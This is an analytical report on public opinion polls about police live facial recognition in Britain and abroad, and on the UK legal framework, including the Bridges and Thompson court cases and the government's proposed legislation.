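Ipsos, working with the Daily Mail, polled 970 adults in England and Wales in February 2026. Of these, 64 per cent supported the government's plan for 40 new camera vans and 17 per cent opposed it. In the question, Ipsos said that the vans would identify wanted criminals in town centres and high-crime areas, but the poll's summary includes no wording about false alerts or the scanning of everyone else. Asked to choose between privacy and catching more criminals, 53 per cent would give up some privacy and 24 per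 cent would not. That choice makes sense only if the cameras work, which 17 per cent of respondents doubted.

The government also has an interest, because it is paying for the vans. The Home Office consulted police chiefs and its own ethics advisers about the questionnaire. The live-camera scenario mentioned that an officer reviews each match, which may reassure people, but left out the deletion of data on people who are not matched, which might have reassured them more. Respondents considered the list of concerns just before saying whether they supported police use, so the question order is unlikely to have inflated support.

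A survey's sponsor seems to affect the choice of questions and headlines more than how people answer a plain question about support. The Home Office, the data protection regulator and Ipsos all found between 63 and 64 per cent in favour. Liberty was a partner in King's College London's survey, but POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, wrote that the survey's results were similar to the Home Office's.

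### The even split in Scotland

Scotland appears to be the exception. In a 2025 survey there, 49 per cent of respondents said they were comfortable with police using live facial recognition and 48 per cent said they were uncomfortable, according to Biometric Update's *Scottish public split over use of live facial recognition by Police Scotland*. Police Scotland does not use the technology and was considering whether to start.

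The survey reported in the Scottish Police Authority's *Findings from the National Conversation* (2025) was open to anyone. The authority and Police Scotland put it on their websites for just over three weeks, and special interest groups passed it on through their networks. People with strong views are the most likely to answer such a survey, and the officer in charge, Gordon McCreadie, said it was "not representative".

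Better samples suggest that opinion in Scotland is close to that in the rest of the UK. Revealing Reality interviewed at least 500 people in each of the four nations and found similar levels of comfort with police use, although its question was not limited to live cameras. POST also lists a survey by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner among those with results similar to the Home Office's.

Even in the open survey, opinion shifted when the questions described specific uses. About 60 per cent of respondents were comfortable with live cameras where there was a high risk of sexual offending or violence against women, in transport hubs to find missing or vulnerable people, and at indoor events that terrorists might attack.

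### Falling support in London

Researchers have to keep asking the same question in the same way to show a change in opinion. In London, the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC) comes closest to doing this. It interviews more than 19,000 residents a year in their homes (MOPAC, 2026).

In the year to June 2026, 77 per cent of Londoners supported live facial recognition to identify violent criminals, according to MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview*. Support had fallen seven percentage points from a year before, too much to be chance in a survey of this size. Big Brother Watch publicised an "8% increase in scepticism" among Londoners that July, but about three-quarters were still in favour.

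In late 2022, MOPAC found 80 per cent support for using the technology to identify "serious" criminals. If the two questions are similar enough to compare, support rose for a while and then fell slightly below its earlier level.

The fall could be a reaction to the cameras, which became much more common during the year, or to the police. In October 2025, a BBC Panorama documentary exposed the behaviour of officers at Charing Cross police station in central London. Trust in the Met dropped sharply within two weeks and stayed low for about three months. Over the year to June 2026, trust averaged 70 per cent, four points lower than before, and the share of people who thought police used stop and search fairly fell by five points. Support for live cameras fell by more than either, so the documentary may not fully explain the fall.

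The ethnic differences in London don't fully match the national ones. In 2022, support for using live cameras against serious criminals was five points below the London average among Black residents and eight points below among people of mixed ethnicity, but seven points above among Asian residents. In the national Home Office survey, however, Asian respondents were more likely than others to say that police should never use live cameras to look for suspects.

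### What people say when they have time to discuss it

In June 2026, the Police Foundation, a policing think tank, held three focus groups with a total of 36 Londoners. Its report, *A safer city through technology?* (2026), says that live facial recognition caused more debate than any other tool. Participants were more willing to accept number-plate cameras and drones, which they understood better. Their support for facial recognition often depended on signs, safeguards, and clear rules about who stores the data and for how long.

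The think tank published its findings to support a speech by the Met's commissioner that day, and concluded that the public backed live facial recognition because people "want the police to start winning again". Participants also asked the police to prove that the technology was useful. The Met had not yet proved its claim that the Croydon cameras reduced crime.

Revealing Reality's eight discussion groups included one of Muslim women, one of people with experience of the criminal justice system and one of people with little access to the internet. Most participants were happy with police use of facial recognition in principle. They were uneasy about what happens to pictures of people who don't match anyone on a list, and some called the technology a "slippery slope", particularly when used at political protests.

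In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, a group of 50 people from varied backgrounds who heard evidence and debated it over several sessions. The council called for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards. The institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes how members met again in November 2022 to advise the data protection regulator on its plans.

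During its consultation on a new law, the Home Office also planned to seek out people who might not answer a traditional public consultation, including groups protected by equality law. This matters because an open consultation has the same weakness as the Scottish survey. A separate Home Office-funded exercise, described in Science and Technology in Policing's *AI in Policing Public Dialogue Publication*, gave 58 people time to question experts, but it covered police AI in general.

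In these discussions, people often moved from debating whether police should use the technology to debating the conditions for using it. Groups like these are useful for finding out which conditions people care about, and researchers can then survey the wider public about them. The groups are too small to show how many people in the country would make the same shift.

### What the discomfort consists of

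Outright opposition is fairly rare. In the representative surveys of 2025 and 2026, between 11 and 18 per cent of people opposed police use, opposed the new vans or felt uncomfortable. Only 3 per cent of the Home Office's respondents opposed live cameras whatever the offence.

Conditional acceptance is much more common. In the Home Office survey, 64 per cent rated the use of live cameras to look for suspects somewhere between "always" and "never" acceptable. These people may support using the cameras to find a murderer at a railway station but object to them outside a school. Politicians who count them all as supporters assume that police will keep to uses these people would accept.

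Many people who support facial recognition are also uneasy about it. In the Home Office's survey, 64 per cent of respondents supported police use and 68 per cent worried about misuse or hacking, so at least 32 per cent did both (64 + 68 − 100). In Revealing Reality's survey, 78 per cent called facial recognition a helpful and necessary tool for public safety, and more than half agreed that police use affects civil liberties and infringes privacy, so at least a quarter of respondents held both views.

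Committed objectors may also have different worries from everyone else. In 2019, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked the 29 per cent who were uncomfortable with police use why they felt that way. The most common reasons were invasion of privacy and the normalisation of surveillance, each chosen by 68 per cent, followed by the lack of any way to opt out, at 62 per cent. The wider public in the Home Office survey worried most about misuse, hacking and mistaken identity. The comparison is rough because the two surveys offered different lists of answers. But better security and fewer errors would address many of the public's worries and few of the objectors', because even an error-free camera would scan everyone who walked past.

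## Why acceptance differs between countries and groups

The British mixture of support and worry is common in other countries too. In 2019, Ipsos asked 20,107 adults in 26 countries about their governments' use of AI and facial recognition to maintain order. According to *Global citizens OK with government use of AI and facial recognition*, about two-thirds would allow it only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation, 19 per cent would allow as much as needed even if people had to give up their privacy, and 16 per cent would forbid it altogether.

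Other surveys have found larger differences between countries and between groups within them. Researchers have tried to explain these differences by people's trust in whoever runs the cameras, the safety they expect in return, their familiarity with the technology and their experience of the police.

### Four countries in 2019

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (*Between security and convenience*, 2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019. Participants were recruited through more than 100 apps and mobile websites that offered small rewards such as vouchers, and they did not know the topic when they agreed to take part. Quotas made each sample resemble the country's internet users in age, sex and region, but they can't correct for the possibility that people who answer surveys for rewards in an app like technology more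 than other internet users do.

The researchers excluded from the main results the participants who had never heard of facial recognition, about 8 per cent. They asked the rest whether they accepted or opposed the technology "in general". *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey but reported all participants' answers to a question about use "in public".

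| Country | Accept in general | Accept in public | Oppose in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67% | 50% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 39% | 33% |
| United States | 48% | 35% | 38% |
| Germany | 38% | 37% | 39% |

The gap between Britain and the United States is too small to mean much. The wording of the question mattered more. Acceptance was 29 percentage points higher in China than in Germany on the general question, but only 13 points higher on the question about public places. The general question also covers phones and payments, and facial recognition on smartphones was particularly common in China, so the answers about public places are a better guide to what people think of street cameras.

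### Answers given under an authoritarian government

Although the survey was anonymous, Kostka and colleagues could not rule out that some Chinese respondents hid their objections because they feared reprisals from the state. This could change the ranking of countries. If one in five of the Chinese respondents who said they accepted facial recognition in public was concealing an objection, true acceptance would be 40 per cent, about the same as in Britain.

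Some of the Chinese respondents' answers look cautious. Asked whether the government had used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, half of them said they didn't know, compared with 30 to 41 per cent of respondents elsewhere. Chinese respondents were also much more willing to accept facial recognition run by central government (60 per cent) than by private companies (17 per cent). They may sincerely trust the state more, or find it safer to criticise a company.

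Other evidence suggests that Chinese people do express objections. In the 26-country survey reported by Ipsos (2019), 18 per cent of Chinese respondents wanted to forbid their government to use the technology to maintain order, compared with 14 per cent in Britain. In a Chinese study of 6,100 people cited by Kostka and colleagues, 83 per cent wanted more control over their data and 75 per cent would have liked the option of proving their identity in a traditional way.

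Even honest answers depend on what people have been able to read. Chinese state media have presented facial recognition as a way to catch corrupt local officials. The authorities have used it to track Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, but only 3 per cent of Chinese respondents thought it increased discrimination. The survey therefore can't show what Chinese internet users would think after an open debate, only what they were willing to tell a researcher in 2019.

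### Who runs the system, and what for

*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports focus groups with 58 people in Britain, Australia and China, followed by a questionnaire completed by 3,124 people in Britain, Australia and the United States. The psychologist Kay Ritchie and her colleagues also wanted to include China in the questionnaire comparison, but could not recruit Chinese respondents through the websites they used.

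Focus group members in Britain, Australia and China tended to trust their own government with facial recognition more than they trusted foreign governments. A British participant found its use in China "absolutely petrifying", while a Chinese participant thought China "may be okay" but worried that the technology could deepen racial bias in American courts. Only participants in Britain and Australia mentioned negative press coverage.

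Ritchie and her colleagues' questionnaire, which ran from December 2019 to January 2020, asked about the same use of facial recognition by different organisations, so the effect of the operator can be separated from that of the purpose. Tracking citizens was unpopular whoever did it, with 25 per cent agreeing that the police should, 26 per cent that the government should and 17 per cent that private companies should. But 89 per cent agreed with the police using facial recognition to search for people who had committed a crime. Support for police use therefore differed by 64 points between the two purposes, compared with at most nine points between the organisations that might track citizens.

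Who operates facial recognition is hard to separate in practice from what it is used for, because people expect advertisers, for example, to use it for advertising. Pew Research Center's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement*, which surveyed 4,272 Americans in June 2019, found that 56 per cent trusted law enforcement agencies to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36 per cent for technology companies and 18 per cent for advertisers. Only 15 per cent thought it acceptable for advertisers to use it to see how people respond to public displays, while 30 per cent accepted employers using it to track attendance.

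Australians' support for facial recognition also depends on how it is used. Researchers at Monash University and the Australian National University surveyed 2,006 adults in April and May 2024. Only 15 per cent supported using the technology to track and target shoppers, and 16 per cent to track workers' location and productivity, according to Monash University's *New survey finds only a quarter of Australians understand facial recognition technology*. But 80 per cent supported using it to identify the bodies of people killed in disasters or wars.

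These figures don't show that Australians would reject a watchlist for violent customers like the one at Bunnings. According to DefSec's *In your face*, research on shops has found more acceptance for identifying shoplifters, fraudsters and antisocial customers than for loyalty schemes or advertising. But 90 per cent of the Australians surveyed wanted to know when and where someone was using the technology on them, and wanted the chance to consent. The Bunnings ruling allows a shop to tell customers it is using the technology without asking for their consent.

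Americans are more accepting of private companies using facial recognition. In the four-country survey, 30 per cent of them accepted companies as operators, compared with 20 per cent of Britons and 15 per cent of Germans. Ritchie and colleagues found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted companies to use the technology responsibly, about twice the share in Britain or Australia. The gap appeared in two surveys with different recruitment methods, so it is one of the more dependable national differences.

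Acceptance also depends heavily on whether the survey question gives a reason for the scanning. Pew found that 59 per cent of Americans accepted law enforcement using facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces. Two years later, it asked about police scanning people "as they walk down the street", without giving a reason, and 68 per cent called this unacceptable (Pew Research Center, *Public more likely to see facial recognition use by police as good*, 2022). More than 60 per cent still accepted scanning at large events and at protests, much as in Britain.

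### Trust in the police and their legitimacy

A person who accepts police cameras may be expressing an opinion about the police more than about the cameras. Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues tested this in London in *Live facial recognition* (2020). Researchers in this field use "trust" for the belief that officers are competent, fair and well-intentioned, and "legitimacy" for the belief that the police are entitled to their power and that people ought to obey them. A woman might think her local officers are slow and rude (low trust) but still believe they have the right to stop her (high legitimacy).

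The researchers found that trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy both predicted whether Londoners accepted live facial recognition. Both beliefs, especially legitimacy, also seemed to ease privacy concerns. Someone who believes the police are entitled to their power may assume they will follow their own rules about deleting facial data, and so worry less about the scan.

The Home Office's later survey is consistent with this, since support for facial recognition rose steadily with trust in the police. But a correlation measured at one time could have several explanations. Trust may lead people to support the cameras, or people may come to trust the police more because they like what the cameras do, for instance after an arrest in their street. Something else may also affect both. For example, a man whom officers searched unfairly at 19 might dislike the police and their cameras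 because of that search, and a campaign to improve his trust might not change his mind about either.

To separate these possibilities, researchers could give a random half of their respondents a true account of police misconduct, then ask all of them about facial recognition. If support were lower in the half that read the account, trust would be a likely cause. The fall in London's support after the Charing Cross documentary can't show which explanation is right, because the cameras were spreading at the same time.

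Trust also does not explain some national differences. In the survey by Ritchie and colleagues, 53 per cent of Americans trusted the police to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 63 per cent of Britons. Yet more Americans were willing to let the police track citizens (32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent of Britons). Part of this difference may come from recruitment, because all the American respondents came from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, while many of the British and Australian ones came from elsewhere.

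### The experience of being policed

American surveys show clear differences by race. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 64 per cent of white adults accepted law enforcement using facial recognition to assess threats in public spaces, compared with 55 per cent of Hispanic adults and 47 per cent of Black adults. Black adults' greater scepticism was specific to the police. They were less likely than white adults to distrust technology companies (34 per cent against 55) or advertisers (52 per cent against 73) with the technology.

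Pew Research Center asked 10,260 adults in November 2021 what they expected to happen if police used facial recognition widely. Among Black adults, 48 per cent thought officers would definitely monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more than others, compared with 18 per cent of white adults. Pew's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* also reports that Black adults were more than twice as likely as white adults to think false arrests would definitely increase (28 per cent compared with 11 per cent). People presumably base these expectations partly on how officers have behaved before.

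Forty per cent of Black Americans thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea for society, and 30 per cent thought it would be a bad one. Sixty per cent accepted scanning at protests, about the same as among white adults, but only 26 per cent accepted it on the street, where people are most likely to meet the police on an ordinary day.

Kostka and colleagues, however, found that belonging to an ethnic minority did not predict acceptance in any of their four countries. The two results may be compatible, because the four-country analysis compared people who held the same views on discrimination, privacy and reliability. If being Black in America makes someone expect discrimination, and that expectation makes them object to the cameras, an analysis that holds the expectation constant will not show the effect of race.

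Experience of policing is therefore a good explanation for the American racial gap, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pew's published comparisons are by race and do not separate people the police have stopped from those they have not. If the explanation is right, white Americans who have been stopped repeatedly should be sceptical too.

### Familiarity

Supporters of the technology sometimes expect objections to fade as people get used to it, and Hartzog and Selinger fear the same. The evidence is mixed. In the four-country survey, frequent users of facial recognition on their own devices were more accepting of it in China and the United States. But people who dislike the technology are less likely to switch it on, so their opinion may have affected their use rather than resulted from it.

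People don't choose how much they are exposed to cameras in public places. This exposure had no clear link with acceptance in three of the countries, but in Germany, people who reported more of it were less accepting. Many of them had probably seen only ordinary cameras. A fifth of German respondents reported seeing facial recognition in streets and stations, though by then only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it.

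Knowing about the technology doesn't have a consistent effect on acceptance either, and learning that a system works well can make people like it less. In 2019, 40 per cent of Americans who had heard a lot about facial recognition thought it was very effective at identifying people, compared with 18 per cent of those who had heard a little. In 2021, those who had heard a lot about its use by police were more likely than others to call it a bad idea for society.

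American support for facial recognition has grown as the technology has spread. According to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025), support for it in general rose from 42 per cent in June 2019 to 48 per cent in August 2025 among registered voters. Each survey covered about 2,000 voters, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Support for facial recognition rose most among Republicans, white voters, young people and richer households, and hardly changed among poorer households. Familiarity can't be the whole cause, because almost everyone has met the technology on phones or at airports, which should have raised support by similar amounts across the population. Republicans were six points more supportive than Democrats in 2019 and 12 points more supportive in 2025. The gap might have widened because of how Donald Trump's administration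 uses the technology, since by 2025 it was using facial recognition in immigration enforcement. A change of party in the White House can't explain the wider gap, because Trump was president in both years.

### Expected safety, privacy and the gaps between countries

Within each country, people's expectations of what facial recognition would do predicted their answers better than their age, income or education did. Kostka and colleagues found that Britons who expected it to improve security had twice the odds of giving a more accepting answer as otherwise similar people who did not. Germans who expected this had three times the odds. Doubling the odds would raise a 50 per cent chance of accepting the technology to 67 per cent.

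Seeing facial recognition as a threat to privacy had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Based on Steinacker and colleagues' figures for use in public, the odds of a more accepting answer among Britons who saw such a threat were about one-fifteenth of the odds among those who saw none. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), which also drew on interviews, again found that privacy concerns had the biggest influence in all four countries. This explains less than it seems to, because "it threatens my privacy" may simply be how people express their objection. It also doesn't explain why some people feel threatened and others don't.

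An explanation for differences in acceptance within a country may also fail to explain differences between countries. The table below shows acceptance alongside some other answers from the 2019 survey.

| Share of respondents who | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in public | 50% | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| Expect it to increase security | 62% | 62% | 64% | 54% |
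| Trust government institutions somewhat or a lot | 85% | 47% | 52% | 55% |
| Expect it to increase privacy violations | 31% | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Think their government has misused surveillance | 13% | 41% | 54% | 46% |

Nearly the same share of people in China, Britain and the United States expected facial recognition to improve security, so expected safety can't explain why acceptance was higher in China. Trust in government is consistent with China's high acceptance but not with the pattern in the other countries, since Britons trusted their institutions least and were the second most accepting.

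Beliefs about past surveillance best matched the differences in acceptance between the four countries. The more people in a country thought their government had misused surveillance, the fewer accepted facial recognition in public. But this could be luck. Four countries can be ranked in only 24 ways, so any one factor has a one in 24 chance of matching the ranking by luck, and the researchers asked about many factors. Acceptance also did not seem to be lower in the former East Germany, where the secret police once watched the population closely. On the general question, it was 40 per cent in the east and 37 per cent in the west, a difference that could easily be chance because only 172 respondents were from the east.

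The evidence is strongest that purpose affects acceptance, because people changed their answers when researchers changed only what the technology was used for. Trust in the operator consistently predicts acceptance within countries, though nobody has shown how far it is a cause. Familiarity is the weakest explanation. Why countries differ remains largely unsettled, and finding out would take comparable surveys in many more places. Such work is scarce. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI, of which only about one in ten compared several countries.

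## The law in the United Kingdom

Most people in Britain who accept police facial recognition do so with conditions, but no Act of Parliament sets any for the technology. Police forces work within general laws that do not mention it and policies they write themselves. Opponents have challenged this arrangement in two major court cases. South Wales Police lost the first in 2020 because its rules were too vague, and the Metropolitan Police won the second in April 2026 with more detailed rules. The government now plans to put the rules into a statute.

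### The patchwork

Police power to use facial recognition in public places comes from the common law, the rules developed by judges, which lets police take reasonable steps to prevent and detect crime. In 2019 the High Court accepted that police need no further power to scan faces, because a camera does not enter anyone's home or touch anyone. For their watchlists, police can use custody photographs, which officers take under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

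Other laws limit how the force uses this power. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it may process biometric data only when strictly necessary for law enforcement. Before it starts, it must write an assessment of the risks to people's rights and how it will reduce them. The Equality Act 2010 requires it to consider whether its plans might discriminate, for instance because the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. This is a duty to investigate and consider the risk, so a force can meet it and still go ahead. The Human Rights Act 1998 forbids the force from breaching the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life (Article 8), free expression (Article 10) and peaceful assembly (Article 11).

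Police and councils must take account of the government's surveillance camera code, although breaking it is not in itself an offence. The College of Policing adds national guidance, and each force has its own policy. A shopping centre that scans its visitors falls under a different part of data protection law from the police, and the Human Rights Act generally doesn't bind it.

A shopper who objected to a police facial recognition van would have no single place to complain. The data protection regulator could investigate how the force handles her data, but she would need a court to rule on whether the force had breached her human rights. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who promotes the surveillance camera code, cannot order a force to stop using the technology.

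### What "in accordance with the law" means

Scanning a face interferes with private life even if the police delete the template at once, so the police have to justify it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the interference must be "in accordance with the law". The rules must be public and clear enough for people to foresee roughly when police will use the power, and they must stop officers from using it arbitrarily. The interference must also be proportionate, meaning that the aim justifies the intrusion.

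A policy that told officers to scan wherever they thought it useful would fail the legality test, even if they always chose sensibly. A policy of scanning every school gate at 8:30am for parents with unpaid parking fines might be clear enough to pass that test, but a court would almost certainly find it disproportionate.

Courts count a published police policy as part of the "law" for this purpose, so a force that fails the test can rewrite its policy and try again without a vote in Parliament.

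### Bridges and South Wales Police

South Wales Police scanned Ed Bridges's face while he was shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest against the arms trade, according to New Law Journal's *Surveillance technology unlawful* (2020). Deka Chambers' *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police* (2020) dates the two operations to December 2017 and March 2018. The software could compare 50 faces a second with a list of fewer than 800 suspects, according to UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it*. Bridges was not on the list, so the system deleted the scan of his face. Liberty backed his legal challenge.

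In 2019, the High Court ruled for the police in Bridges's challenge to their use of facial recognition. Bridges then won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

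The judges found that the force's policy left individual officers too much choice over whom to look for and where. Its watchlists could include suspects, people wanted by the courts, and anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, a category an officer could have used to list a suspect's sister or a local campaigner. The policy also gave officers no proper criteria for choosing a location. The judges therefore held that the interference with Bridges' private life was not in accordance with the law.

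The force's impact assessment was inadequate for a related reason. The force assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to private life, so it never properly dealt with the risk that officers would have too much discretion.

On equality, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had never taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased, either by itself or through an independent test. The court did not find that the software was in fact biased. The supplier would not reveal what faces it had used to train the software, which it considered commercially confidential. The force had looked at the sex and ethnicity of the people who set off alerts, but it couldn't compare them with everyone else who had walked past, because the system had deleted those faces to protect passers-by. Forces now rely on laboratory tests with volunteers to measure bias.

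Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges did not need to settle the point, because they had already found the policy unlawful, but they discussed it anyway. Bridges argued that they should weigh the benefits of each operation against its effect on everybody the cameras scanned. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible and wrote that adding thousands of other people in the same position did not make it weightier, since it was "not a question of simple multiplication".

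This reasoning makes it hard to challenge live facial recognition on the grounds of its scale. A judge who follows it has to treat each scan as a tiny intrusion and cannot add the intrusions together, however many faces the police scan. Such a test leaves almost no room for Hartzog and Selinger's worry about what mass scanning does to a whole society, though Parliament is free to give that worry more weight.

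Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called the result a narrow victory. The ruling did not ban the cameras, and it set out fairly precisely what a lawful police policy would have to contain. South Wales Police rewrote its documents and later resumed scanning.

### Thompson, Carlo and the Metropolitan Police

On 23 February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

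Thompson's brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson, according to the legal blog Inforrm. The police had therefore stopped the alleged victim. Brothers often look alike, so the mistake is weak evidence of how the software treats strangers, but it does show that a wrong match can quickly lead to a threat of arrest when the person doesn't cooperate.

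Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. Carlo said she had avoided protests and public events because of the cameras. Two High Court judges unanimously dismissed their claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The claim concerned only a policy that the Met adopted in September 2024, nearly seven months after Thompson's stop, so the judges did not rule on how officers had treated him.

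The Met's policy allows live facial recognition in three use cases. Police may scan places with high levels of crime or where missing people are often found. They may also scan to protect major events and important infrastructure, or when they have specific intelligence that someone they are looking for is likely to be at a place. The Met cannot use the cameras for anything else without changing the policy.

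The claimants objected mainly to the first use case, arguing that it let officers scan almost any busy part of London, but the court disagreed. For crime hotspots, the policy names five categories of people whom police may put on the watchlist, each tied to types of offence or court orders. The Met identifies hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for its local command area.

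The claimants also thought it too subjective for the Met to rely on "operational experience" as well as data. The court took the phrase to mean the evidence-based knowledge of the whole force. It described the chain of approval as "a far cry from the 'hunch' or 'professional intuition' of an individual officer".

Those quoted words come from an earlier case about a power to stop and search people without suspicion. Britain's highest court upheld that power in 2006, and the High Court relied on that judgment for its definition of arbitrariness. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2010 that the power was too wide. The Met's policy has far more detailed criteria than the stop and search power had, but the earlier case shows that judges can disagree when applying the same test to the same rules.

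The hotspot method is clear, but it doesn't restrict the cameras to places with a lot of crime. The Metropolitan Police ranks hexagons within each command area, so about a quarter of the hexagons will qualify in a quiet suburb, as in the West End. A suburban street could therefore be a hotspot when a central London street with more crime is not. The judges refused to consider the claimants' expert reports on how much of London the policy covered because the reports would not help to decide whether the policy was lawful.

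### What the High Court was not asked

The claimants accepted that the police have the power to use live facial recognition and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They also did not bring a separate claim under the equality duty or challenge the use of cameras at major events. The judges therefore decided only that the Met's rules are clear enough, not whether it is right to scan hundreds of thousands of people to make a few hundred arrests.

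William Page, a law lecturer at Birmingham, writes about other gaps on the Inforrm blog. Two of the Met's watchlists were the same size, which suggested that officers had used one list in two places, although they are supposed to compile a new one for each operation. The court accepted that this might have happened, but it was judging the policy, not how officers followed it. The judges also called it "speculation" to ask how the policy would apply to permanent cameras. The Met had finished its Croydon pilot of fixed cameras the month before, and within two months it announced more.

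Thompson said after the judgment that he intended to appeal. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, other forces that copy the Met's criteria can expect to pass the same test. A future claimant could still argue that a particular operation was disproportionate, or that the force hadn't properly considered its effect on ethnic minorities.

### The government's proposals

The government began consulting on a new law before the High Court ruled. The Home Office said in its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), published on 4 December, that it would respond within 12 weeks. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026 and the response came out on 4 November, nearly 38 weeks later. The department received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and said it did not treat them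 as representative of public opinion. The "strong support" ministers found in the consultation is therefore weaker evidence than the department's own survey.

Ministers intend to pass the law as part of the Police Reform Bill. It would give police specific powers and duties for biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). It would also cover other public bodies in England and Wales that use the technology for law enforcement or for some kinds of safeguarding. That should include councils such as North Tyneside, which uses its cameras to detect crime and find vulnerable people.

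The law would require police use of facial recognition to be proportionate and led by intelligence, with officers scanning only when they believe "wanted people could be present in an area". Wanted people could always be present in a city centre on a Saturday. If Parliament's wording required no more than that, the law might restrict police less than the Met's present policy does.

A new independent watchdog would take over the work of the existing oversight bodies and have wider powers. It would advise on standards and check whether police forces comply. In extreme cases it could ask a court for an injunction forbidding a force to use the technology, which the present commissioner cannot do. The watchdog would still have to persuade a judge, and the scanning might continue while it prepared its case.

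The planned requirement for independent bias tests would make the lesson of Bridges a general rule. The Home Office also said police could start using the replacement for their biased image-search software in 2027.

The government would write a legal code of practice for the police in consultation with the watchdog. For someone in Thompson's position, the code could matter more than the bias tests, because a system that is equally accurate for every group may still confuse two brothers. It could set out how officers should respond after a match, for instance by accepting a bank card as proof of identity before asking for fingerprints.

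### A separate code for businesses

The consultation focused on law enforcement, although shops scan faces too. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page proposed common standards for police and private operators in public places. A shopper may pass a police van and a supermarket camera within a minute, and a wrong match at either could lead to a humiliating confrontation.

The government chose a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime. It wants them to use the technology responsibly and in a way that supports the police. Separate rules make sense because shops need to protect their stock, while only the police can arrest people on a warrant. The code could also address cases like Danielle Horan's by setting out what evidence a shop needs before it lists someone and how quickly it must answer a complaint. But data protection law already requires shops to be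 fair and accurate, so a code would add little unless somebody enforced it.

### The Commissioner's questions

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose work the new watchdog would absorb, supported the plans but said they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code. The difference matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

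Webster also asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured under the law, who would decide whether a technology works and is acceptable, and how the rules for businesses would be enforced. He asked whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. He welcomed the prospect of national standards because he had seen forces run live operations in different ways. He wanted Parliament to be able to add new technologies later because he expected facial recognition to spread to ordinary street cameras, body-worn cameras and drones.

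Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had gone further in his *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation*, asking for an independent regulator to approve high-risk uses in advance. Such a regulator could refuse an operation before the cameras scanned anybody, whereas an injunction can stop a police force after it has broken the rules.

### What civil liberties groups want in the bill

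In June, before the government responded, eleven organisations, including Liberty, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the End Violence Against Women Coalition, signed Big Brother Watch's *Joint statement on facial recognition technology* (2026). Many of them consider the technology an unacceptable risk in many settings, but they offered its terms as a practical minimum, comparable to the limits in European law.

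They would prohibit live facial recognition except for three purposes. Police could use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, to find an adult suspected of a serious crime, or to find people at high risk, such as kidnap victims and some missing people. A crime would count as serious only if the suspect was likely to get at least four years in prison. Using the likely sentence rather than the statutory maximum avoids the loophole that Big Brother Watch had warned about, but officers would have to predict a suspect's sentence before any trial.

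A judge or an independent body would have to approve each operation beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency. Officers would first have to try other ways of finding each person, such as house-to-house enquiries. Unless there was an imminent threat, they could not scan people at protests, schools, places of worship, health centres or polling stations.

The groups' most restrictive demand is that officers have reasonable grounds to believe each person on a watchlist will be at the location. The government's proposal would require only that wanted people could be there. Manchester's watchlists held around 9,000 faces, and no force could have grounds to expect 9,000 particular people on one street. The groups' rule would therefore end large watchlists and allow only short ones based on intelligence about individuals. It would also rule out many of the arrests that police now cite as successes,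 unless officers had known where to look for each person. Supporters of the cameras will see this as effectively a ban, while the groups see it as what "strictly necessary" should mean.

The statement would also restrict searches of recorded images to serious crimes and to lawfully held custody photographs, ending searches of passport and driving-licence pictures. Only law enforcement bodies could use live cameras. The groups and the government disagree sharply on that point, because a code for businesses is written on the assumption that shops will keep scanning.

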